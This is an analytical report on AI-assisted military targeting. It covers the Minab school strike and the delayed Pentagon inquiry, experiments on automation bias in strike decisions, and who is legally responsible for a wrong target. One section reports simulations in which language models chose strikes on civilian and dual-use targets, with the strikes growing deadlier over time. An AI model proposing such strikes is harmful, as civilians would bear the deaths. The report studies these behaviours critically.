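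### Why "AI error or human error" is a poor question

Much of the public argument about Minab has been about whether a machine or a person made the mistake. The answer is clear when software produces a false target or an analyst misreads a good photograph, but not when the software mainly affects how many targets people have to check.

In a hypothetical example, analysts have a total of 200 hours a day to check targets, and 2% of the records they use are out of date. With 100 targets a day, each gets two hours, and two have outdated records. If analysts find 90% of such errors in two hours, about one wrong target gets through every five days. The force then adopts software that proposes 1,000 targets a day, without adding analysts. Each target now gets 12 minutes, and 20 have outdated records. If analysts find only 30% of the errors in that time, 14 wrong targets get through every day.

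That is 70 times as many as before. A factor of ten comes from the larger number of targets and a factor of seven from the weaker checks. The software has made no mistakes, because it copied each record accurately. An inquiry into any one of the 14 strikes would find an old record and an analyst who missed it, and would probably call this human error. The file on an individual strike would not include the most damaging decision, which was to strike 1,000 targets a day with only enough staff to check 100 properly.

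Commanders are still responsible. They decide how many of the software's proposals to use and how many analysts to employ, and they could have held back every target that nobody had recently checked. The example also explains only errors that people miss for lack of time. If commanders saw the warnings about old intelligence and dismissed them, as CNN's sources say, their decision would have been wrong however much time they had.

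Software could also have prevented the strike. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times article, reports that some targeting experts want software to compare target coordinates with public services such as Google Maps, so that a person can review any anomaly. A computer could do this for 1,000 targets in very little time. The check would produce false alarms, and public maps of Iran contain errors, but a reviewer can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes. A force that uses AI to find targets would struggle to argue that this check was not feasible.

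But the check would achieve little if commanders could ignore its results. CNN's sources said the military already had alerts, which suggests it lacked a rule that stopped a strike until someone had dealt with them. After the strike, the Pentagon announced a new programme for AI agents, software that carries out a series of tasks with little supervision. These agents could be used to check old records or to add more targets to the queue.

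### Nine months of inquiries

An American official told the Associated Press that the military knew almost immediately that something had hit the site of the school. Within a week it completed the first two stages of its battle damage assessment, which cover basic questions such as whether a strike hit and damaged its intended target. On 5 March Reuters reported that an internal inquiry had found that American forces were likely responsible.

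President Trump said publicly in March that, in his opinion, Iran was responsible for the strike. He later said he wasn't certain and would accept the result of the Pentagon's investigation. Hegseth said the matter was under investigation and that the United States never targets civilians. He also accused Iran of moving rocket launchers close to schools, but did not link this to Minab. When The New York Times published the preliminary finding of American responsibility on 11 March, Trump responded, "I don't know about that."

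Human Rights Watch said in *Iran* (2026) that the reported findings showed a violation of the laws of war, not just "a blameless mistake". Six Democratic senators asked the Pentagon how and why the strike had happened. In March, the military gave the investigation to a general from outside CENTCOM, whose team interviewed service members involved in the strike.

The general's findings reached CENTCOM in April. An official later told CNN that the process was then delayed because the causes, which included layers of mistakes going back years, needed further investigation. On 19 May Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end" and promised to make the findings public. According to Shalev, he also conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. This is the closest any senior officer has come to publicly accepting responsibility.

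Trump gave two incompatible accounts of the strike in June. He said "mistakes are made" and nobody had done it on purpose, but he also said, on 24 June, that missiles had been flying all over the place and "I don't think it was us." He said he had not read the Pentagon's report.

In July more than two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified version of the findings within a week, and a plan to prevent another such strike. They noted that, if Iran's figures are correct, the Minab strike would be the American military's worst civilian casualty incident since 1991, when it bombed a shelter in Iraq and killed more than 400 people. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was still going on.

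Three days later CNN reported that the military had never ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, go through all the available imagery and intelligence to work out what happened. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that the military almost always orders this review straight after a notable strike, but had not done so by early July. One of CNN's sources said this was because the review could not run at the same time as the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025. That month the agency's assessment of American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" them, and the agency's director later lost his job.

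Keeping the two inquiries separate and choosing an investigator from outside the command are reasonable grounds for a short delay. They are less convincing after April, by which time the general had submitted his findings. CENTCOM also shared what investigators had learned with only a few officers while other commanders were still planning strikes on Iran. If other database entries had the same fault, the people best placed to catch them may not have known what to look for.

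In September, Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, filed a resolution to impeach Hegseth that cited the school. The UN mission published its report the same month. According to Shalev, the mission had written to Washington three times and received no answer. On 15 October Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's own report had been nearly finished for months, and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff it would be withheld until after the midterm elections of 3 November at the earliest. A policy analyst quoted in Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) suggested that the administration did not want to remind voters of the deaths.

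As of early December 2026, a month after the elections, there is no public sign that the Pentagon has released the report, disciplined anyone or paid any of the families. The families in Minab have had less acknowledgement than Al-Rawi's family in Iraq, which received a two-line letter, even though the evidence of American responsibility is strong and the number of dead is far larger. Relations between the two governments are part of the reason. The United States has little wish to pay people in a country it has been fighting, and the Associated Press found that Iran's political use of the attack has made independent reporting harder.

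### A Chinese ship and a mistake found in time

Another error that spring caused no deaths. An AI-assisted report wrongly linked a Chinese ship to nuclear materials, and preparations to intercept the ship followed. Somebody found the mistake before the interception was complete.

The entry for the school was less likely to prompt doubt than the claim that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear materials. Such a claim is new and alarming, and acting on it risks a confrontation with a powerful state, so senior people have good reason to ask where it came from. The school's entry was old and routine. It described one more building on a base that everyone agreed was a target, and it was one of about a thousand entries.

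Intercepting a ship also takes time, and a crew can turn back before boarding. If they had boarded, the search would have found no nuclear materials and exposed the mistake. A missile strike leaves much less opportunity to discover a mistake, so the checking has to happen before launch. The ship case shows that people can catch a serious error when they have time and a strong reason to look, and they probably had the time before the Minab strike. One caught error does not show that review of AI-assisted intelligence is generally reliable, since nobody has published how many such reports were wrong or how many of the mistakes reviewers missed.

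## Experiments on human reviewers and language models in decisions to strike

Armed forces that use AI to propose targets usually point out that a human approves each one. This protects civilians only if the human notices the bad proposals and rejects them. Researchers have tested whether people do this, first with members of the public and more recently with military cadets. People seem to correct a machine fairly well when they can check its advice themselves, but poorly otherwise. The participants were students, cadets and volunteers, not officers from working strike cells.

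Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, such as when an analyst approves a strike on a baker because software has scored him as a fighter. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software raised no alarm, such as when an analyst overlooks a playground that the software did not mark. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's output even though it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

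Both faults have killed people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft and killed three people. The automated identification had failed, and the crews routinely relied on the automatic settings. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give an example of the reverse. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. By their account, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected the identification. If CNN's sources are right about Minab, commanders also disregarded a correct software warning that their intelligence was old.

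### Random advice about whom to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports on a simulated drone campaign, run with 135 people in a university laboratory and then with 423 people online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. After a robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, they answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

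In experiments conducted in a laboratory and online, a robot gave participants random opinions on their decisions about whether to kill. The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, and the researchers had reminded them that a mistake could kill children. Yet when the robot disagreed, participants reversed their decision in 61.9% of cases in the laboratory and 66.7% online. Their accuracy at identifying targets fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory, and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. When the robot agreed with them, they almost never changed their answer.

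Participants did not defer blindly to the robot. Those in the laboratory who changed their answer had been about 49% confident in it, compared with 66% among those who kept theirs. People were also more reluctant to abandon the answer "civilian" than the answer "enemy", so the robot's advice did not entirely override their concern for civilians. The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants changed their identification in 68% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and in 65% with a machine that gave its answer in a text box.

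Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task bears little resemblance to targeting. A real analyst can look at the image again or ask for another source, whereas these participants had only a fading memory to check the robot's advice against. That advice was random, and no army would knowingly use software that guesses at random. The experiments also had no human adviser for comparison, so they cannot show that people defer more to machines than to other people.

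Nobody told participants whether they had been right, although feedback would soon have shown them that the robot was unreliable. The task was realistic in this respect. Officers in Gaza also seldom received feedback, because the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed.

Participants also had an advantage over officers working from a list of proposed targets, because they formed their own view before receiving the machine's advice. An officer who first sees a man's name already labelled "fighter" has no earlier judgement to defend. He might accept wrong advice more readily than Holbrook's participants did, although these experiments did not test that.

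### Civilians and cadets identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn used a task that participants could check. They recruited about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Sweden. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using features such as the shape of its tail. In most rounds they then received advice, which they could accept or reject. The advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, and the researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. They randomised whether the advice was right.

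Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. They did so most often when the adviser was a well-tested human. When the adviser was still in testing, they changed their answers more for an AI than for a human. The predicted chance of changing an answer on an AI's advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand.

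The advice was often right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that corrected an error rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their knowledge of AI increased. Knowledge of AI seems to have helped them tell good advice from bad.

The 2026 study contradicts Horowitz and Kahn's argument that members of the public would do this task much as military personnel would. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, completed the same experiment. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the trials analysed, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. When only trials with wrong advice were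 counted, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

Both rates probably understate how often people gave up a right answer when the AI contradicted it, because the trials seem to include those in which the AI repeated the participant's own answer. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and four of the nine possible conditions involved an AI, which gives about 524 trials, close to the 516 in the analysis. A cadet who made the same mistake as the AI and stuck to it would therefore count as having rejected wrong advice. But this is unlikely to explain the cadets' advantage, since they were more accurate in practice, at 77% against 52%, and so probably had more right answers to give up.

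The same problem undermines another result. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and interpret this as algorithm aversion. But only about half of the advice was correct, and a cadet who was right from the start had no reason to change their answer. Most of these "rejections" may be cases where the cadet already agreed with the AI.

The cadets' 8.3% is far below the roughly 60% in Holbrook's experiments. The two figures measure different things, since Holbrook's covers only disagreements and includes cases where the robot happened to be right. Even so, the gap is very large, and the ability to check is a likely reason for it. That ability also matters in the Minab and Gaza cases. An analyst with a recent photograph of the Minab school could have compared it with the database entry, but an officer in Gaza who listened to a voice to confirm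 that a Lavender suspect was male learned nothing about whether he was a fighter.

West Point cadets are also far from representative of a strike cell. They were about 22 years old, and most finished the survey in around 12 minutes, with no lives at stake. Officers have more experience and can consult lawyers and other analysts. But they get tired, and they may have a commander demanding more targets. They may also have fewer colleagues to catch a mistake. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps using Maven matched the targeting performance of a cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

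Real software is also right more often than the experimental advisers were, which could make its errors harder to catch. An officer who has approved 50 sound proposals in a row has little reason to expect the next to be wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

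An experiment on individual judgement also cannot detect a fault in the orders. Kahn and colleagues note that if standard procedure requires staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, senior commanders are responsible, not a biased operator. +972 Magazine's sources described such a rule for Lavender's lists. Even a very sceptical West Point cadet would have made little difference under that rule.

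### Whether training, time or a different display helps

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching helps to explain the cadets' results, but they say they cannot prove it. Every cadet learns the basics of AI and practises making decisions with serious consequences. Yet in the researchers' statistical model, which also included background in AI, trust in AI and practice scores, only belonging to the West Point group predicted whether a participant followed wrong advice.

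West Point cadets differ from other students in many ways besides their lessons. The academy selects them, they expect to command soldiers, and those who took part received a little course credit. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. The public had also answered in 2022, before chatbots were widely used. A better test would be to teach half of a class about automation bias before the experiment and the other half afterwards.

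The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and 4.6% of the time when told that it was still in testing. It made almost no difference whether the adviser was described as an AI or a human. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, and it is sensible to listen more to a tested adviser. But in this experiment the "tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other, so the label was no guide to accuracy. Trained officers therefore still depend on whoever tests the software. The Israeli officers who heard that Lavender was right 90% of the time had no easy way of knowing how loosely the reviewers might have defined a correct answer.

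There is less evidence about the effect of time. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, participants changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds allowed seven seconds instead of ten but also hid more of the aircraft, so the effect of time alone is unknown. A three-second difference also provides little evidence about the choice that matters in targeting, between something like the 20 seconds one officer described in Gaza and an hour. More time will help only if the analyst can use it to obtain new evidence.

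Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on planning healthy meals, in which measures that made people think before relying on the AI reduced their overtrust in it. Holbrook's team suggests two such measures for displays used in decisions about killing: requiring a period of deliberation before the advice appears, and showing the advice only on request. Their own data support neither. Their participants committed to an answer before hearing from the robot, and most still deferred to it.

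The German defence company HENSOLDT and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB make a more detailed proposal in *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025). In one scenario, software that analyses the view through a submarine's periscope cannot classify a vessel as military or civilian. The screen displays a warning that the operator's help is needed and shades the parts of the image that influenced each possible classification. The operator sees that a harpoon shifted the result towards "military", and recognises the vessel as a fishing boat.

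Unlike a bare score, this display would give the operator a specific error to look for. It works in the example because the software's confidence is low and the harpoon is visible, but a mistake made with high confidence would trigger no warning. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, write that the most effective designs make users verify the output independently, and that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

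Even the effects of good training may fade on the job. *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (Ringquist and Thompson, 2026), by two instructors at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, applies Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability, acquired through practice, to judge what is right in a particular situation. An officer who repeatedly defers to software, they argue, gradually loses the judgement needed to reject its advice, even if the software makes better decisions than he would. They also accept that an officer who habitually ignores a useful tool lacks prudence. Their argument is philosophical, and experiments that last a few minutes cannot test it. Researchers would have to follow the same officers for months and test them on cases without the software.

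### Language models as advisers

The advisers in these experiments answered a single question about a single target. Armed forces are now also developing language models that would draft whole plans. In a Pentagon project called Thunderforge, the company Scale AI and its partners are building software to draft operations plans and orders and test them in simulated war games. What such a model will propose partly determines how much a reviewer would have to catch.

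In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute tested three language models in simulations of an air war involving six fictional nations. In each simulation, one model controlled all six nations for 14 turns. Each turn, it chose three actions for each nation from a menu of 30, which ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

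He measured legal risk by counting strikes on two kinds of target. The rule of distinction prohibits strikes on civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Dual-use targets, such as a power station, serve both civilians and the military, and striking them may be lawful. To measure civilian harm, he gave each of these targets an expected death toll by averaging the deaths in three real attacks from the past decade. The expected toll was five for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 221 for a residential city.

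| Result | Llama 3.1 (Meta) | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Gemini 2.5 (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with any strike on a civilian target | About two-thirds | About one-third | About one-sixth |
| Civilian targets struck per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use targets struck per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
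| Expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

Llama 3.1 struck significantly more civilian targets than Gemini 2.5, but the three models did not differ significantly on dual-use targets. All three became more harmful as the war went on, so a commander who tested a model only on the opening moves of a crisis would underestimate the harm it might later propose.

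The setting of the war made less difference than the choice of model. The number of civilian targets struck did not vary significantly by region. Compared with the South China Sea, Gemini 2.5 struck dual-use targets 82% more often in the Middle East and 56% more often in Eastern Europe, while Llama 3.1 struck them 48% more often in Eastern Europe. With only ten simulations for each model in each region, the study could easily have missed smaller differences. Drinkall also kept the nations anonymous, so the results cannot show whether a model would value the lives of particular peoples differently.

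The menu of actions probably influenced the results. Half of the 30 actions were strikes, which Drinkall notes may have encouraged aggression. But the models did not choose at random. If each nation took all its turns, a simulation contained 252 actions, and random choices would have produced about 42 strikes on civilian targets. Even Llama 3.1 made fewer than four. The harm measure also counts strikes on military targets as causing no civilian deaths, so it would miss civilians killed in a strike on a command post underneath a block of flats.

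Drinkall did not compare the models with human officers, so the results cannot show whether a model would make a staff's plans more or less lawful. All three models are out of date. OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 series and Google has released Gemini 4, while Meta had replaced Llama 3.1 with Llama 4 before the study appeared. In another 2025 test, Mavi and colleagues gave models unlawful targeting orders and recorded whether they refused. Neither test covers the models of late 2026 or versions that companies have adapted for military use, such as Defense Llama, which Scale AI built on Llama 3.

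*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* tests whether a model will choose to attack civilians whom it can recognise as civilians. A human reviewer would probably catch most of the violations in this benchmark, because the menu uses plain terms such as "refugee camp" or "civilian hospital". The errors in Gaza and Minab were harder to see because the record was wrong, and the proposal looked like a strike on a fighter or a military building. A model with a perfect score on the benchmark could still have relayed the false entry for the school.

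### Civilians' lives and felt responsibility

A reviewer who has the facts right may still give civilians less weight because a machine proposed the strike. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) came close to testing this. For three months, 62 American military cadets took part in a command exercise in which an assistant helped them gather intelligence and validate targets. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21.

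The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which millions would die. They had five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save the civilians (about six million deaths) to sacrificing all the civilians to save the soldiers (about four million). After making a first choice, they received written advice from their assistant to minimise total deaths, which meant letting more civilians die. Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their choice, 49% of those advised by the robot and 48% of those advised by the human.

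The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their choice again. By the end, about a third of all the cadets were more protective of civilians than at first, and only one was less so. One cadet wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," but the robot was not measurably less persuasive than the human.

The cadets readily shifted their answers toward the latest advice. This is worrying if software gives the advice, because the same software can advise every headquarters at once, while a misguided human adviser reaches only a few people. The order of the advice may explain why the cadets ended up more protective of civilians, since Tossell and colleagues always gave the civilian-protection advice last. They had no group that answered three times without advice. The human-advised group of 21 was also too small to rule out a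 modest difference between the robot's influence and the person's.

None of the experiments described here measures moral exclusion directly. A cadet who accepts four million civilian deaths to prevent six million military ones may still regard every civilian as a person to whom moral rules apply. A direct test might give officers identical files, with the strike proposal attributed to software in half of them and to an analyst in the rest. It would ask the officers how many civilian deaths they would accept and whether considerations of fairness apply to the people in the building. If the answers did not differ between the two versions, the software would be an unlikely source of any moral exclusion.

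*Influence of AI Behavior on Human Moral decisions, Agency, and Responsibility*, a preprint, provides more direct evidence about responsibility. Cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack when enemies were present and an attack risked collateral damage. The researchers varied the AI's moral behavior. The published version, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025), reports that the cadets' explicit sense of responsibility fell when they worked with either of the two AIs.

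But the cadets' implicit sense of agency, the feeling of causing an event, rose in the morally difficult situations. Psychologists usually measure this indirectly by asking people to estimate the time between an action and its result, which seems shorter when they feel they caused it. The cadets may therefore have felt closely involved in an attack and still assigned themselves less responsibility for it. A lower responsibility rating does not show that they checked less carefully or attacked more often because of the AI.

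*Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* describes an experiment in which people divided money with a recipient and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved the AI gave significantly less. People were more likely to involve it if they had a stronger concern for others or attributed more responsibility to the AI. The researchers conclude that an AI offers an easy way to shed moral responsibility. But participants chose whether to use the AI, so some may have used it because they already intended to give less. Keeping some money is also very different from approving a strike, and officers often cannot choose whether to use the software.

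The money experiment suggests that selecting conscientious reviewers may not be enough, since people who care about others may have the most to gain from a machine that eases their conscience. B., the officer who said he felt like a stamp of approval when he reviewed Lavender's names, had some of the reduced sense of responsibility that the cadets reported. But he might have felt the same if a colleague had compiled the names by hand.

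## Who can be held responsible in law for a wrong target

An officer's legal liability for a strike depends on what he did, knew and intended, not on how responsible he feels. Under those tests, often nobody is guilty of a crime when a strike hits the wrong person.

In an invented example, an armed force uses software to find members of an armed group. The developer warns in the manual that one in ten of the men the software flags is not a member. The software flags a plumber because his phone is often in the homes of known fighters, where he repairs the pipes. An analyst looks at the entry for 15 seconds and approves it. A commander orders the strike, and a missile kills the plumber. The analyst, the commander, the developer and the state might each be held legally responsible for his death, but the law applies a different test to each.

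### Intent, knowledge and honest mistakes

Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that to convict somebody of a war crime, a prosecutor must show intent, knowledge or recklessness as well as a contribution to the death. An officer who lists a plumber as a target because of a private grudge intends to kill a civilian. One who recognises the name as that of his informant's plumber, and approves the strike anyway, knows that the target is a civilian. One who suspects that the list includes many civilian tradesmen and doesn't care is reckless. An officer who never considers that possibility, though a careful colleague would have, is negligent, which does not normally make him guilty of the war crime itself.

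The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), requires both intent and knowledge unless it provides otherwise. Under Article 30, a person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Awareness that it might occur is not enough, so the general rule excludes recklessness. Customary law is sometimes broader. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient in the case of Stanislav Galić, a general whose forces shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. Whether a reckless officer is guilty could therefore depend on which court tries him.

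A mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility under Article 32 of the *Rome Statute* if it negates the required mental element. If the analyst believed the plumber was a fighter, he did not mean to attack a civilian. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, points out that this protects even a grossly negligent soldier, such as one who kills a child because he honestly mistakes a stuffed toy for a grenade. A court can still disbelieve the soldier, and is more likely to do so if the mistake is a strange one.

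Many civilian deaths could fall under this rule. Heller cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it caused half of civilian casualties in Afghanistan.

### The analyst

On the facts given, the analyst probably committed no war crime. A prosecutor would need evidence that he did not believe the entry, such as a message telling him that the man was a plumber. His 15-second check suggests carelessness, and would suggest recklessness only if he knew that a check that short could not catch a mistake.

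Bo (2025), a researcher in international criminal law, expects this area of law to change. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (AWS stands for autonomous weapons systems), Bo reasons that when people mainly supervise software, the usual fault will be a failure to supervise. Courts would then ask what risks the supervisor could have foreseen and understood.

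That could make it easier to convict the analyst, which would not necessarily be fair. Bo cites research on aviation accidents, where pilots continued to get the blame even as automated systems took over more of the flying. She also uses the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik's term "forced error" for a person's mistake that the rest of the system made inevitable. If the analyst's orders gave him 15 seconds per name, his failure to discover the plumber's trade was close to a forced error.

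### The commander

The commander ordered the attack, and the *Rome Statute* punishes people who order crimes as well as those who carry them out. But he too believed that the man was a fighter, so a prosecutor who charged him with ordering a war crime would face the same problem of proof.

Command responsibility is a separate basis for liability. Under Article 28 of the *Rome Statute*, a commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew about them, or should have known in the circumstances, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, so a commander cannot avoid liability by never asking what his staff are doing. Civilian superiors are liable only if they knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

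Command responsibility requires that a subordinate committed a crime, so it may not cover even a commander who lets his staff approve names in 15 seconds. If the analyst made an honest mistake, he committed no crime, and the commander had none to prevent or punish. The software cannot take the analyst's place, because nearly all scholars agree that a machine cannot be a criminal subordinate.

To convict a commander over a subordinate's crime, the prosecutor does not have to name the subordinate. The Yugoslavia tribunal held in the case of Naser Orić, a Bosnian commander, that it was enough to identify the culprits as members of a group under his control. If 12 analysts share one login and one of them knowingly approves strikes on civilians, their commander could be liable even if nobody finds out which analyst did it.

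### The developer

The warning in the manual helps the developer. Sparrow argues in *Killer Robots* (2007) that when a manufacturer discloses that a weapon may attack the wrong targets, the people who choose to use it take on the responsibility. If the developer's tests had shown the software mistaking tradesmen for fighters, and the company had left this out of the manual, the commander would have a better defence and the developer a worse one.

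In a similar example from Heller, a programmer knows that a weapon confuses police uniforms with military ones, but the officer who uses it does not, and the weapon kills a group of policemen. Heller thinks the programmer could be guilty of aiding and abetting a war crime. This is doubtful, because aiding normally requires somebody else to have committed the crime, and the officer is innocent. The Rome Statute's rule on aiding also requires the purpose of facilitating the crime, whereas a company that hides a defect usually just wants to sell its product. The statute also covers committing a crime through another person, whether or not that person is guilty, but a prosecutor would probably have to show that the programmer controlled what the officer did, and few contractors have that power.

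Another difficulty is that the developer may have written the code years before the strike, after which other people supplied data, set thresholds and approved the target. Bo expects courts to ask whether the developer could have foreseen the result, which may be impossible to establish if nobody can reconstruct how the software produced it. She also raises the possibility that officials could be liable if they carried out the legal review of new weapons that Additional Protocol I requires.

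### The state

A state is responsible if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out this test in 2001. The acts of a state's armed forces count as acts of the state, even when soldiers exceed their orders. Nobody has to identify a guilty soldier, and the general rules do not require intent. A responsible state must stop the breach and make reparation, such as compensation.

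However, a mistaken strike is not automatically a breach. Lawyers disagree about whether a state violates the duty of distinction when its forces honestly and reasonably mistake a civilian for a fighter. The plumber's family would have a stronger claim under the duty of precautions, because they could rely on the manual, the 15 seconds and the number of analysts available without proving what anyone involved was thinking. The state could not defend itself by saying that one official bought the software, another set the time limit and a third ordered the strike, since it is responsible for all of them.

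After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, a committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor concluded that the aircrew was not responsible for being given the wrong target. It also advised against pursuing senior leaders, because another agency had given them false information. But the United States paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, without admitting legal liability, and later agreed to pay $28 million for the damage to the embassy.

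*The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) likewise separates the legality of a strike from the question of who answers for it. It examines whether the attack on the school broke the law of war and leaves American accountability to a second article.

### The responsibility gap

The criminal law's difficulty with the plumber's death resembles an older problem in philosophy. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are to blame only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between different actions. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. The operator is then responsible for the results if the machine works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not.

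A machine that learns while in use upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that records which kinds of ground were easy to cross, uses that record to cross a new stretch and falls into a hole. The operator did not command it to go there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle acted on what it had learned after landing. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases where nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to take responsibility for them.

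Sparrow applied this reasoning to war, imagining an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The weapon is built to make its own choices, which its programmers could not predict and the commander could not control. Punishing the machine would be meaningless unless it could suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act independently of their commanders' control but are too young to bear the blame. He argues that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, and that without this "we treat our enemy like vermin". Such treatment comes close to moral exclusion. Sparrow concludes that using the weapons would be unethical.

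The plumber's case is less extreme. One person approved the strike, another ordered it, and the software made the kind of mistake its manual described. Sparrow accepts that human approval avoids his problem for the time being, but says a version of it remains when people rely on an AI's information, as a fighter pilot does when a screen labels other aircraft friend or foe. Kreuder (2026), in *Dodging Blame*, adds that a gap in responsibility can be large or small, so software that only proposes targets can still create one. He applies this to the strike on the Minab school, though he admits that his account of AI's part in it is speculation.

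Another of Matthias's examples fits the plumber's case better. A system diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist, and its designers deliberately made it prone to false alarms so that it would miss fewer cancers. Matthias does not blame the programmer for a false alarm if everyone knew about this limitation. He says society has decided that the benefits outweigh the risk. That seems fair to patients, who bear the risk but may also benefit. The plumber had no say in the decision to use the targeting software, which was supposed to protect people on the other side of the conflict.

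### Heller and Bo on human and machine mistakes

Heller replies that arguments like Sparrow's compare machines with idealised humans. Real soldiers also kill civilians without anyone being criminally responsible, for instance when wind carries a bomb off course or when a drone operator mistakes mourners at a funeral for fighters. An accountability gap is therefore a reason to ban autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the one that already exists. Heller adds that software may leave a better record of orders than people do. Involving many people may even help a prosecutor, because at least one of them is more likely to have known about the fault.

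Bo agrees that the gap already exists but refuses to use it as a baseline. She attributes it partly to laws written mainly to punish intended harm, and partly to a lack of political will to deal with unintended harm. She quotes the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan on how everyone in a targeting chain can blame somebody else, and adding software gives them one more thing to blame.

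Bo also doubts that the comparison is possible. Armed forces seldom publish figures on how often their people misidentify targets. There is no agreed limit on how often a weapon may be wrong before it is inherently indiscriminate, and Bo asks whether it would be 50% or 70%. An accuracy rate from one sample may not hold in the next battle. Most importantly, people and software make their mistakes together. People choose the data and labels, and the software then influences what other people decide, so blaming the plumber's death on only "human error" or "machine error" would leave out part of the explanation.

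Heller (2025) says in a rejoinder, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, that psychologists have studied human error well enough to predict mistakes in combat. He adds that armies cannot train soldiers for every situation either, or expose them to a realistic fear of death. He proposes that a state may use an autonomous weapon only where it proves that the weapon follows the laws of war at least as well as soldiers would. He concedes that Israel's reliance on Lavender and the Gospel is a significant cause for concern, but he argues that automation bias does harm only when the software is wrong, and that people cause the problem when they overrule software that is right.

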